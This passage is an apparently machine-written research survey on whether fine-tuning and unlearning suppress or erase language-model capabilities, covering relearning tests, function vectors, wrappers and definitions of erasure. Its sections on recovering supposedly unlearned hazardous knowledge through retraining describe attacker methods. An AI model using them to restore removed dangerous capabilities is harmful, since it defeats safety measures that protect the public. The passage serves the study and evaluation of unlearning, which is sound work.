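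Small flaws in a dataset can greatly change the result of a relearning test. In an earlier version of the birthdays dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different dates, and the test recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

### Why the two kinds of fact may differ

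Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, which seems plausible. During pretraining, a model probably meets the accession of Juan Carlos many times, in different wordings and next to related facts about Spain. It may learn several routes to the date, and unlearning may block only the ones it trains on. A birthday learned from a few similar sentences would probably have fewer routes. Still, this is one collection, and random birthdays differ from historical dates in more than how the model learned them.

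The low recovery could also mean that the birthdays were still in the model and the test failed to recover them. Deeb and Roger checked this with a model in which they knew where the birthdays were stored. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half. Unlearning could not change the weights that had learned the birthdays, so any birthdays the model stopped giving were suppressed. To make the test harder, they required the model to keep answering about other people from the same collection, so it could not stop giving birthdays altogether.

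Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be removed and was 82% on those to be kept. Retraining then quickly raised accuracy on the first group to 83%. The test can evidently detect suppressed birthdays, which makes it more likely that the two methods in the main experiment had destroyed most of the birthdays they were meant to remove. This also means that testing an unlearning method on facts added by fine-tuning may overstate how well it works on facts from pretraining, which are usually the ones people want to remove.

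### Skills and failed recoveries

Held-out retraining suits facts because facts can be independent of one another, whereas skills have overlapping parts. Nobody could write 628 programming exercises that teach nothing useful for another 157, so a model that improves on the held-out exercises may have remembered how to program or may have learned from the retraining. Deeb and Roger had this problem even with a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, because some asked what a piece of code would do. They removed those questions and near-duplicates with a strict filter, which left 785 of 3,260 questions and discarded many that probably would not have affected the test. For a skill, the only real option is to train a comparable model that never learned it and see whether that model needs 150 steps or 1,000 to learn the skill.

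A failed recovery is harder to interpret than a successful one. Retraining on some facts brings back the held-out ones only if the same mechanism hides both. If unlearning had hidden each fact separately, in a different part of the network, retraining on 628 of them could leave the other 157 hidden. Stone and Jupp's result is consistent with this, since the more spare weights a network has, the less its unpractised associations gain from retraining on the others. Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the weights carry no information about the answer, and one failed attempt at retraining can't establish that.

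The attempt may also have been too weak. Deeb and Roger ran their test on a model protected by RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning won't easily restore it. They tried many more learning rates and training lengths than elsewhere, and with the right settings the model did as well as the original did after fine-tuning. Someone who had tried only a few settings might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

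## Suppression, or knowledge that is kept but not used

Facts that return after retraining on other facts are an example of suppression. A capability is suppressed if it meets three conditions. First, the network had it before the new training. Second, the network does badly on the old task in normal use afterwards. Third, some change that does not supply the tested content raises the network's score above what a network that never learned the task would reach after the same change. "Normal use" has to be defined, for example as a list of prompts, because a capability can appear with one kind of prompt but not another.

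Many losses are only partly suppression. Suppose a model's score falls from 95% to 30%, and a recovery test then raises it to 80%. A model that never learned the task gets 40% after the same test. With $S$ for the score in normal use and $R$ for the score after the recovery test,

$$\text{suppressed part}=R_{\text{after}}-\max(S_{\text{after}},\,R_{\text{never}})=80-40=40\text{ points}$$

The score fell 65 points in total. Of the remaining 25 points, 10 may have come from the test itself. The other 15 never came back, either because the new training destroyed that part of the ability or because the test was too weak to detect it.

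Suppression, a state of a model's weights, differs from refusal, which is a behavior. A model can decline to explain how to pick a lock whether or not it could explain it, so a refusal alone is no evidence of stored knowledge. A model with a suppressed capability may also answer readily and be wrong instead of refusing. A wrong answer points to suppression only if the model could once have given the right one. This condition is easy to overlook when nobody tested the pretrained model before fine-tuning.

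The form of a wrong answer isn't enough to tell whether knowledge was lost or suppressed either. *SEFE* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, separates superficial forgetting, where the model answers in the wrong style, from essential forgetting, where the format is right but the content is wrong. Rewriting a tenth of the training data in four other question styles substantially reduced superficial forgetting. However, a well-formed wrong answer can also come from suppression, as it did in the language model that partly recovered its invented biographies.

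Tang and colleagues list several analyses that trace some of the decline after fine-tuning to how models access and apply knowledge they have kept. These analyses differ on what goes wrong.

### Misjudging the task

A language model has to infer from the prompt which task it faces. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that fine-tuning biases this inference, so that the model keeps its older abilities but tends to use the newly learned ones, even on prompts that call for the older ones.

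A small regression problem shows how this could work. A model reads one pair of numbers, $x$ and $y$, and has to estimate the slope $w$ in $y=wx$, where $y$ includes some random noise (with a standard deviation of 0.5). In the old task, the slope can be any number, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In the new task, it is always 1 or −1. Given $x=1$ and $y=0.8$, the best estimate is 0.64 for the old task and almost exactly 1 for the new one. A model that can do both should weigh them by how likely each task is:

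$$\hat w\approx P(\text{old}\mid x,y)\times 0.64+P(\text{new}\mid x,y)\times 1$$

This pair fits the new task about 1.3 times as well as the old one. If fine-tuning has left the model assigning the old task a probability of only 1%, the pair lowers that probability further. The model answers 1 and seems to have forgotten how to do ordinary regression. If the user multiplies $y$ by 5, it becomes 4, which is so unlikely with a slope of 1 or −1 that the model assigns the old task a probability of 99.9% and estimates a slope of 3.2. Dividing by 5 gives 0.64, the old answer. The user has recovered the ability by moving the prompt away from the fine-tuning data and converting the result back.

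Palit and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. However, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* that support for the hypothesis came from synthetic data and small networks, and that the hypothesis needed a direct test in large language models.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran such a test on four Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion weights. They split a model's prediction into two factors:

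$$P(y\mid x)=\int P(y\mid x,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is a task, $P(\theta\mid x)$ is how strongly the prompt $x$ calls up that task, and $P(y\mid x,\theta)$ is the probability that the model answers $y$ when doing it. Because the factors multiply, a model that can do a task perfectly still fails if the prompt doesn't call up that task.

To find what represents a task inside a model, researchers gave the model prompts with worked examples and recorded the average activation of each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which usually made the model fail, and restored the recorded averages one head at a time. The task's function vector is the sum of the averages for the ten heads that helped most.

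After fine-tuning each model on a series of language tasks, the researchers added the original model's function vector for an old task to the activations at one layer. This raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of picking the likeliest continuation of a passage, by an average of 7.3 points. Subtracting the vector of the task just learned raised one score from 39.5% to 49.1%. Neither vector was made from the answers to individual test questions, so the gains suggest that some of the ability had survived.

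The recovery was partial, since the original models had scored between 58% and 82%. The researchers also tried five layers and reported the best, which biases the result upward. Some of the gain may not be recovery. An earlier paper by some of the same people, *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), found that adding a similar vector notably improved the original model on some tasks, before it had forgotten anything.

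Worked examples should help a model that has misjudged its task, because they show it what to do. They did help the coding models that had appeared to forget much under a plain chat prompt. But after Llama-2-7B-chat was trained on a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score with five worked examples fell from 59% to 24%, about the level of guessing, while its score without examples fell only from 58% to 47%. Jiang and colleagues think that fine-tuning had made the model associate even prompts with examples with the new task. They may be right, but a hypothesis that allows prompts to either help or hurt is hard to test with prompts alone.

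Sometimes a model gives an answer that obviously belongs to another task. Sun and colleagues describe a model that had to say whether one sentence follows from another and answered "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a task it had learned later. They collected 100 failures per task and had a computer search for a meaningless string of text to append to each question. With these strings, the models got more than 90% of the answers right.

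This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the search ran separately for every question and targeted either the right answer or the opening of a correct line of reasoning. When a question has only two or three possible answers, such a search might push any model to the right one. Running the same search on a model that never learned the task would test this.

Sun and colleagues also gave models the start of a correct line of reasoning and let them finish it. By their own check, the first 20% of the reasoning did not directly give away the answer, and with it the models with 7 and 13 billion weights recovered in part. Steady recovery on two tasks took 40% of the reasoning for a Llama model with 13 billion weights and 80% for a Qwen model with half a billion, and by then the reasoning may well have supplied the answer. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting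 in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that a model's performance on a task depends mostly on the first few tokens of its answer, so a wrong opening makes the rest go wrong. If that were the whole explanation, a few correct opening words should have been enough to restore performance.

### A thin change over an intact ability

Fine-tuning might also leave the old computation running and add a small step that changes its result. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, call such a step a wrapper. They looked for wrappers in networks trained on tasks simple enough to define by a procedure, so they knew what the network should compute. By their definition, a network has a capability if a linear readout from some layer gives the right output for every input of the relevant kind, even if the network's own answer is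 wrong.

In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often a letter occurs in a string. In some versions, nearly all of its training was on counting a's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the network could get every answer right by counting a's as before and adding one. It apparently did something like this, because it failed on strings where the shortcut gave the wrong number. Its accuracy at counting a's also collapsed.

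The researchers then searched for the units whose removal most reduced the loss on the old task. Deleting 5 to 15 of them restored the ability to count a's and made the network worse at the new task. The search used old examples, but choosing so few units to delete is unlikely to have taught the network to count. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the activations. These results were clearest when fine-tuning used a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. At a tenth of that rate, probe accuracy dropped in networks that had rarely been trained to count b's before fine-tuning.

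The retraining results were more mixed. Networks that had often practised b's in pretraining could count a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely practised b's took about 3,000. A network pretrained on b's needed 4,500 steps, at the higher learning rate, to learn to count a's perfectly. The networks with little practice on b's therefore needed only about a third fewer steps, even though a wrapper was supposed to have left their old ability almost untouched. This is a rough estimate, as the learning rates may differ. The deleted units are better evidence for the wrapper than the retraining is.

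Jain and colleagues repeated the test with small language models that write children's stories to order. They pretrained the models to include features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Filtering twists out of the fine-tuning data did little to suppress them. Depending on the learning rate, 44% or 69% of the stories still had one. Adding randomisation cut this to 12%, the same as in a control model never trained on twists. After 30 steps of retraining at the higher learning rate, the fine-tuned model put twists in 56% of its stories, compared with 31% for the control.

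Nearly all the percentages in this comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories, and 56% against 31% would be nine stories against five. The loss on stories with twists is more convincing, because in the fine-tuned models it dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

The wrapper finding applies to some new tasks more than others. In the counting experiment, the researchers built a shortcut into the data that made the old ability useful. They also tested a transformer whose weights they had compiled from a written program, so that it attended only to the letter it was counting. Fine-tuning changed this attention pattern only when the learning rate was fairly high and the data offered no shortcut. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate on a task that does not use the old computation may therefore change much more than a thin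 outer layer.

### Losing the link between facts and questions

A model can also store a fact but lose the ability to give it in answer to a question. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, invented people with six attributes each, including a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them. The old task was to answer questions such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" They trained the model on questions about only 50,000 of these people, so they could check that it answered questions about the others from their biographies.

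The new task used the same kinds of question about 20,000 people who had not appeared in any biography. Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps, accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half, which were about different people. The copy from step 150 got nearly 100% right, and the copy from the end of training got 96%.

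With 67,200 possible birthdays, 300 universities and 263 employers, guessing can't explain this recovery. The curves for the fall and the recovery aren't directly comparable, because one tracks the probability of the correct first token and the other counts complete correct answers. But the model had also fallen to 11% on complete answers, so it recovered about 85 percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They formally define it as a sharp rise in the loss on the old task after new training, which is fully reversed by further training on data that shares no knowledge with either task. Taken literally, this definition excludes their own result at the end of training, because 96% is not quite full recovery, so it is more useful to report how much performance was recovered.

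They attribute the fall to a loss of task alignment, meaning the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task. Their measurements of the weights partly support this. The first 150 steps of the new training changed the weights within nearly the same set of directions as the old question training had, which suggests that those steps were undoing the old training. Later steps moved the lower layers in nearly perpendicular directions.

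It is still strange that training on identically worded questions should undo the ability to answer them. Perhaps the reason is that the model had nothing stored about the new people, so looking up a biography no longer paid off. (Palit and colleagues suggest a more concrete form of lost alignment, in which all the old representations shift together towards the new answers.)

The disruption of starting a new round of training does not fully explain the collapse, because lower learning rates delayed it, in one case until about step 1,000, but did not prevent it. There was little forgetting when each task added only 20 or 200 new people, presumably because the model could learn so few without large changes.

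Since the lower layers seemed to matter most, Zheng and colleagues tried freezing them during the new training. Freezing eight layers raised final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 40%. The best result from freezing, 44%, came from freezing seven layers and stopping as soon as accuracy on the new task passed 99%. Elastic weight consolidation reached only 13% at a setting that still let the model learn the new task. Replay with a fifth of the old data reached 77%.

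The theory behind freezing is less persuasive than the result. It treats the network as a stack of $L$ linear layers and limits how far small weight changes can move the final output $X^L$:

$$\|\tilde X^L-X^L\|\le L\,\epsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\|X^0\|$$

Here $X^0$ is the input, $\tilde X^L$ is the output after the changes, $\delta$ limits the size of each layer's weights, and $\epsilon$ limits how much they change. Training fewer layers lowers the limit on how far the output can shift, but the actual shift may not be smaller. For a given number of frozen layers, the limit is the same whichever layers they are, so the evidence for freezing the lower ones comes from the measurements.

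Freezing can also lower accuracy. When a model with 410 million weights learned question-and-answer pairs in ten stages, freezing its two lowest layers after the first stage raised its final accuracy on the training questions from 36% to 42%. Freezing six layers throughout all ten stages lowered it to 30%, probably because too little of the model could still learn.

### Performance as alignment plus knowledge

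Zheng and colleagues summarise their view in a formula:

$$\text{task performance}=\text{task alignment}+\text{underlying knowledge}$$

Taken as arithmetic, this sum can't be right. A model that stores every fact but can't use any of them answers no questions, yet the sum would still count the stored facts. A product comes closer. If a model stores a share $k$ of the facts and can use a share $a$ of those, it answers $a\times k$ of the questions. With $k=0.96$ and a score of 11%, $a$ is about 0.115. But this value was calculated to make the equation balance, not measured, and one could do the same for any model with any score.

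The formula is therefore a definition, which no experiment could refute. The empirical finding is that retraining on questions about some people restored the answers about others. If it hadn't, the loss would have counted as a loss of knowledge under the same formula.

There is also a problem with how the paper defines knowledge. An appendix counts a fact as acquired only if the model can use it to answer a question. By that standard, the model had lost most of its knowledge at step 150. The argument needs a looser standard, under which a fact counts as known if the model can give it after retraining that doesn't supply it. (Jain and colleagues' standard, a linear readout from some layer, is different again. A fact could meet either of these and fail the other.)

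In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tried to measure knowledge and instruction following separately. They presented each test item both as plain text to complete, such as "The capital city of Japan is", and as an instruction, such as to choose the capital from a numbered list. They then trained Llama-2-7B-chat on six tasks in turn. On general tests, its average accuracy fell by 10.2 points with instructions and rose by 1.9 points with plain completion. The model seems to have become worse at following instructions while keeping what it knew.

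Sun and colleagues object that the training used instructions while the test of knowledge used completion, so the two scores come from different settings. The objection is fair, but any test that tries to separate knowledge from instructions has to leave the instructions out. A more basic problem is that completing a sentence is itself a task, and a model can lose its alignment with that task too. A high completion score therefore shows that the fact is still in the model, but a low score doesn't show that it is gone.

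### Which remedy should work

The explanations differ in what they predict about repair, and about where the loss should be visible in the first place.

| Cause of the suppression | What should bring the capability back | Where the loss should be worst |
|---|---|---|
| The model misjudges the task | A different prompt, with the weights unchanged | Prompts that resemble the new training data |
| A wrapper changes the result | Deleting a few units, or brief retraining | Inputs on which the added step acts |
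| Facts have lost their link to questions | Retraining on some of the questions, which restores the rest | Questions, but not plain completion |

The differences matter because not everyone can apply every remedy. Any user can change the prompt, but deleting units requires access to the weights. Retraining requires that access and some of the old material, or at least questions of the same kind.

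Brief retraining on old examples is the least useful remedy for telling the causes apart, because it should work for all of them. It would remove a wrapper, rebuild a lost link and help a model identify its task. The biography experiment used this kind of retraining, so it does not rule out that the right prompt would also have worked. A better test would be to give the collapsed model the start of a biography sentence, such as "Curtis Chase Emley was born on". If only the link to questions is missing, the model should still complete the sentence correctly.

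Methods for preventing forgetting give some further evidence. If forgetting comes from changes in how prompts call up tasks, keeping that process steady should help. Jiang and colleagues did this in 2025 by penalising changes to the function vectors of the tasks in training, which raised Llama-2-7B-chat's general scores by an average of 5.4 points without worked examples and 17.5 points with them. This fits the idea that the model misjudges which task a prompt calls for, but penalising changes to important activations would probably also protect the ability itself. Freezing the lower layers is similarly ambiguous, since it protects both what those layers store and how the model uses it.

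More than one cause may act in the same model. For instance, if every old answer shifts towards the new ones, the shift could be called a lost link, because of what the model can no longer do, or a wrapper, because a small change would repair it.

If a small model had no spare capacity and overwrote its old learning, these repairs should help it little more than they would help a model that never had that learning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, networks quickly stopped using old grammar rules but kept representations of those rules for far longer before losing them too, so a repair that works early in fine-tuning may fail later.

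## What it would mean for a capability to be erased

One successful recovery is enough to show that a capability was suppressed. Erasure is harder to establish because it is a claim about every possible recovery attempt, including untried ones. Researchers define erasure by the information left in the weights, by comparison with a retrained model, or by the effort recovery takes, and a capability can count as erased under one definition but not another.

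### No information about the fact

Deeb and Roger define removal with a thought experiment that compares two worlds. In the real one, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. In the other, it was founded in 1949, and the training text gives that year instead. A developer trains a model in each world and applies the same unlearning procedure to both. If the procedure removes the fact completely, nobody can tell from the final weights which world they came from. The weights may still differ because training is partly random, but the differences don't depend on the founding year.

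Let $Y$ be the answer and $W$ the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if the mutual information between them is zero:

$$I(W;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid W)=0$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone examines the weights, and $H(Y\mid W)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If both years are equally likely beforehand, $H(Y)$ is one bit.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large network, but a recovery test can set a lower limit. Suppose a test recovers yes-or-no facts with 80% accuracy, and each answer is equally likely beforehand. The remaining uncertainty per fact is then at most

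$$-0.8\log_2 0.8-0.2\log_2 0.2\approx 0.72\text{ bits}$$

so the weights hold at least 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits per fact. For 157 independent facts, this comes to at least 44 bits. The true amount may be higher. Weights that held 60% of the facts outright and nothing about the rest would also allow 80% accuracy, with lucky guesses making up the difference, and they would hold 0.6 bits per fact.

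The calculation assumes that the test supplied none of the information. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), tests of unlearning often supply some through prompts or fine-tuning, and testers should minimize this. The prior odds also matter, because if 80% of the true answers were "yes", a model that always answered "yes" would score 80% without containing any of the information.

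An accuracy of 20% implies the same 0.28 bits, since reversing every answer would give 80%. Training a model to avoid the right answer can therefore leave a clear trace of it. If a model gives almost no probability to 1948 and about the same probability to every other year from 1940 to 1960, the gap reveals the right year. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, call this the "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide a training example makes it more noticeable.

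### The same as a model trained without the data

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning by comparison with the retrained reference model, which never saw the forget set. With $\Theta'$ for the model after unlearning and $\Theta_R$ for the reference model, unlearning is exact if

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta')=\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over all the models that the procedure could produce with different random choices. Approximate unlearning only requires the two distributions to be close. One common version, borrowed from research on privacy, requires for every set $S$ of possible models that

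$$\Pr[\Theta'\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R\in S]+\delta$$

and that the same holds with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ swapped. Take $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$. If half of all retrained models would answer "1948", then between about 44% and 56% of unlearned models would too. Researchers can also compare the models' behaviour instead of their weights.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for procedures that try to match a retrained model. Refusal training, fact editing and methods that disturb activations may all be useful, but they don't have that aim. The label affects how researchers evaluate results. Many studies count wrong answers about the forget set as success, although a retrained model would still get some of those questions partly right. A model that refuses them all then scores better than the retrained model it is supposed to match.

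*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) also argues for stricter terms, but defines "unlearning" differently. It calls removing particular examples "untraining" and reserves "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Suppose 1,000 training documents teach a dangerous technique and the forget set contains 50 of them. Untraining should produce a model that learned from the other 950, which may well know the technique, while unlearning should produce one that learned from none of the 1,000. Both proposals are sensible, but they contradict each other, so readers still have to check which reference model a paper uses.

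Matching a retrained model also limits the information left in the weights. Golatkar and colleagues prove that if $Y$ is any property of the forget set, then

$$I(Y;W)\le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(W\mid D)\,\|\,P(W_0\mid D_R)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the full training data, $D_R$ is the part to keep, and $W_0$ are reference weights produced without the forget set. If the divergence is zero, an attacker learns nothing about the forget set from the weights beyond what the retained data already imply.

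### Recovery that costs as much as first learning

Another way to define erasure is by what an attacker has to spend. Let $C$ be the smallest amount of training that brings a model up to a chosen level of performance. The capability is erased if

$$C_{\text{after}}\ge C_{\text{never}}$$

where $C_{\text{never}}$ is the cost for a comparable model that never learned it. This is the same as finding no savings due to memory. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) treats relearning time as a proxy for the information left in the weights. The definition has the advantage of covering skills as well as facts, and someone worried about misuse probably cares more about the attacker's costs than about bits.

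However, resistance to training can also make a capability slow to relearn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained language models on web text after removing the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens. For some models, they also took a gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents every 50 pretraining steps, to lower the probability the model gave that text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted such papers as well as a model pretrained on the unfiltered text. At about a billion weights, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the one with added gradient ascent needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.

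By the cost definition, the second model has erased medicine more thoroughly than a model that hardly studied it. Yet it is the one that trained on the medical documents, if only to make them less likely, so its weights may hold more information about them. Glarou and Jaggi also applied RMU, the unlearning method that disturbs activations, to the filtered models. This raised the cost by 34% to 47%, although there was little medical knowledge left to remove. (The filtered model caught up after reading about as much text as a short novel, so the measure may reflect the style of medical writing as much as knowledge of medicine.)

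### Hard cases

The definitions disagree most clearly on these cases:

| Case | Zero information | Matches a retrained model | Recovery costs no less |
|---|---|---|---|
| After retraining without a fact, the model can infer it from other text | Not erased | Erased | Erased, if the comparison model had the same other text |
| A general skill such as arithmetic | Does not apply | Applies only if someone can identify the data that taught it | Applies |
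| Weights scrambled with a short secret key | Not erased | Not erased | Depends on who has the key |
| Weights replaced by random numbers | Erased | Not erased | Erased |
| A skill learned from data that must be deleted | Does not apply to the skill | Erased if the skill falls to the retrained model's level | Erased if relearning is as slow as first learning |

Suppose a developer deletes every statement that the WHO dates from 1948 and retrains the model, but one remaining document mentions the organisation's fiftieth anniversary in 1998. The new model can work out the year, so its weights hold information about it, even though the model perfectly matches one retrained without the deleted statements. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by limiting their definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital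 of France may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. They consider this a policy question, which seems right. Someone who wants their own records deleted may accept that a model can infer things from other people's text, but someone trying to remove instructions for a weapon would not.

The information definition does not work for arithmetic. Since 7 + 5 is necessarily 12, there is no uncertainty about the answer, and the formula gives zero information even for a model that adds perfectly. The retraining definition needs a forget set, which is hard to isolate because a model can learn some arithmetic from prices, dates and football scores. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such general capabilities from their definition, giving the example of edge detection, which a network can learn from almost any photograph. The cost definition still works if researchers can agree on what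 a comparable model without arithmetic would be and can afford to train it.

The secret key separates what the weights contain from what anyone can get out of them. With unlimited computing power, an outsider could try every short key until a working network appeared, so the mutual information is still there. In practice, the outsider gets nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that reflects this:

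$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

$\mathcal V$ is the set of prediction methods an observer can use, and $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the uncertainty that remains with the best of them, first without access to $X$ and then with it. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only methods that a real attacker could run, encrypted weights provide almost none. A linear probe measures usable information too, for an observer limited to linear classifiers. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) gives the same account of encrypted text, which is harder to classify although its mutual information with the label is unchanged. For someone with the key, of course, recovery takes moments. (If the key were random and as long as the weights themselves, the scrambled weights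 alone would hold no information at all.)

Weights replaced by random numbers contain no information, and retraining them would take far more training than teaching a working model one new skill. Only the retraining definition rules out this result, because a retrained model works. Golatkar and colleagues' definition allows it, so they add a separate requirement to keep the loss on the retained data low. A model that outputs noise may still contain information, because randomising only its last layer would ruin the output but leave everything in the earlier layers intact.

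Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and later has to remove its influence. If the model refuses the original problems but is still better at mathematics in general, the data still influence it. The retraining definition requires the improvement to disappear, unless a model trained without the data has it too. The model could meet the information definition despite this influence, because it might keep a general method without a trace of any particular solution.

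### Why one model is not enough

Measuring mutual information requires comparing the weights that training would produce under different answers, but any actual set of weights comes from training with only one answer. The retraining definition also requires many runs, because models retrained on the same data with different random seeds have different weights. The distance between an unlearned model and one retrained model therefore partly reflects chance. A practical alternative to training many models is to test many independent facts in one model, but this gives an average and doesn't show whether any particular fact is gone.

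Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting a model's weights cannot prove that a training example has been deleted. Different groups of examples can produce almost the same gradient step, so a developer could replace each step that used the deleted example with one that didn't, and claim to have reached the same weights without it. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that an outside auditor must be able to check that procedure. This matters a lot for legal deletion but less for hazardous knowledge, because a model that can explain how to make a weapon is dangerous however it was trained.

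*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) objects that the retrained model may be unknown or impossible to audit, and proposes a criterion based on outputs alone. This is easier to check, but a model whose capability is only suppressed could satisfy it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives bounds under which a model's outputs reveal very little about a fact while its internal representations still contain it.

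### Why cheap methods can't match retraining

Even a developer who accepts the retraining definition may be unable to meet it cheaply. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set, such as gradient ascent. Their theorem concerns two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. The models start with slightly different weights, and after $t$ steps of gradient ascent on the forget set the difference is

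$$\Delta_t=(I+M)^t\,\Delta_0\qquad\qquad M=\tfrac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U$$

where $X_U$ contains the $k$ inputs of the forget set and $\eta$ is the step size. The difference grows because gradient ascent moves a model faster the larger its error already is. If the models differ by 0.1 in some direction and the gap grows by 20% per step, it reaches 3.8 after 20 steps. Their predictions eventually differ so much that they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

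The order of training can affect unlearning even when the retrained reference stays the same, so giving each order its own reference would not account for the effect. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three always came in the same order, and only the position of the refusals changed. Removing the refusals therefore leaves the same training sequence and the same reference every time. When the refusals were unlearned, the effect on mathematics accuracy could differ by more than 20 percentage points depending on where they had been in the sequence. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last.

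The result rules out a universal unlearning method that needs neither the retained data nor the model's history. It does not cover methods that also use retained data, prepare for unlearning during training, or come with a proof based on stronger access. Yoon and colleagues would still keep the definition, arguing that a goal can be worth stating even if nobody can reach it yet.

### What recoveries and failures prove

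A single recovery can show that a capability is present, if neither luck nor the test itself can explain the result, but a failure shows only that a particular attack did not work with a particular number of tokens. If an attack succeeds with 2 million tokens, the minimum needed is at most 2 million. If a hundred other attacks fail with 1 million, a minimum above 1 million becomes more likely, but someone may still find an attack that needs fewer. The comparison model needs an equally thorough search. Otherwise, its minimum will look too high, and ordinary learning in the other model will look like a retained capability.

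Deeb and Roger suggest that accuracy close to chance means the mutual information is probably low. This may be a fair guess for ordinary networks, but the encrypted weights are a counterexample, because they still contain the information even though every practical attack fails to recover it. The calculation that gave 0.28 bits can therefore set only a lower limit on the information that remains. An upper limit has to come from knowledge of the procedure, such as a verified record of retraining or a proof about the unlearning algorithm. Golatkar and colleagues derive such a limit and show that their method removes everything if the loss is quadratic and training follows its gradient exactly. Deep networks meet neither condition, so the guarantee is only approximate for them.

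### Erasure as a matter of degree

It seems natural to treat erasure as a matter of degree, since bits, distance from a retrained model and the effort needed for recovery are all quantities. Interference can leave part of an old answer in the weights, as in the model whose output fell from 1 to 0.64, and it would be misleading to call that answer either erased or intact. How much erasure is enough depends on the attacker. *Forgetting Outside the Box* calculates a much lower limit on the information an attacker can get from one query than from the weights. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) rank unlearning on three levels: behavioural suppression, weakened internal representations and true forgetting, which means equivalence to a retrained model. They consider the lowest level enough to stop users from extracting copyrighted text, but require true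 forgetting for hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger likewise acknowledge that safety doesn't strictly need complete removal.

The main argument against measuring erasure on a scale is that different conditions can get the same score. A model that has the knowledge but resists retraining and a model that lacks the knowledge might both need 2 million tokens to recover a capability. A better attack could sharply reduce that number for the first model, but it could not extract a missing fact from the second. Averages also hide what matters to individuals, since a procedure that removes 99% of a database may still leave one person's address intact.

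A scale also makes it easy to call a capability erased too early. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light fine-tuning would. RMU meets that standard, although retraining on other facts brought back most of the pretraining knowledge it had supposedly removed. It seems better to report the degree of removal as a measurement, along with the attack, its budget and the comparison model. The word "erased" seems best kept for the end of the scale, where the weights give no attacker any advantage over starting with a model that never learned the capability.

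## How suppression and erasure unfold during training

Suppression and erasure can be successive stages of the same fine-tuning run, so a test may find either one, depending on when training stopped. Two studies from late 2026 tracked forgetting over time, one using an artificial grammar and the other using facts about invented people. In both, the network stopped giving old answers long before it lost the knowledge behind them, but the studies explain the slow loss that followed differently.

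### A grammar that loses half its rules

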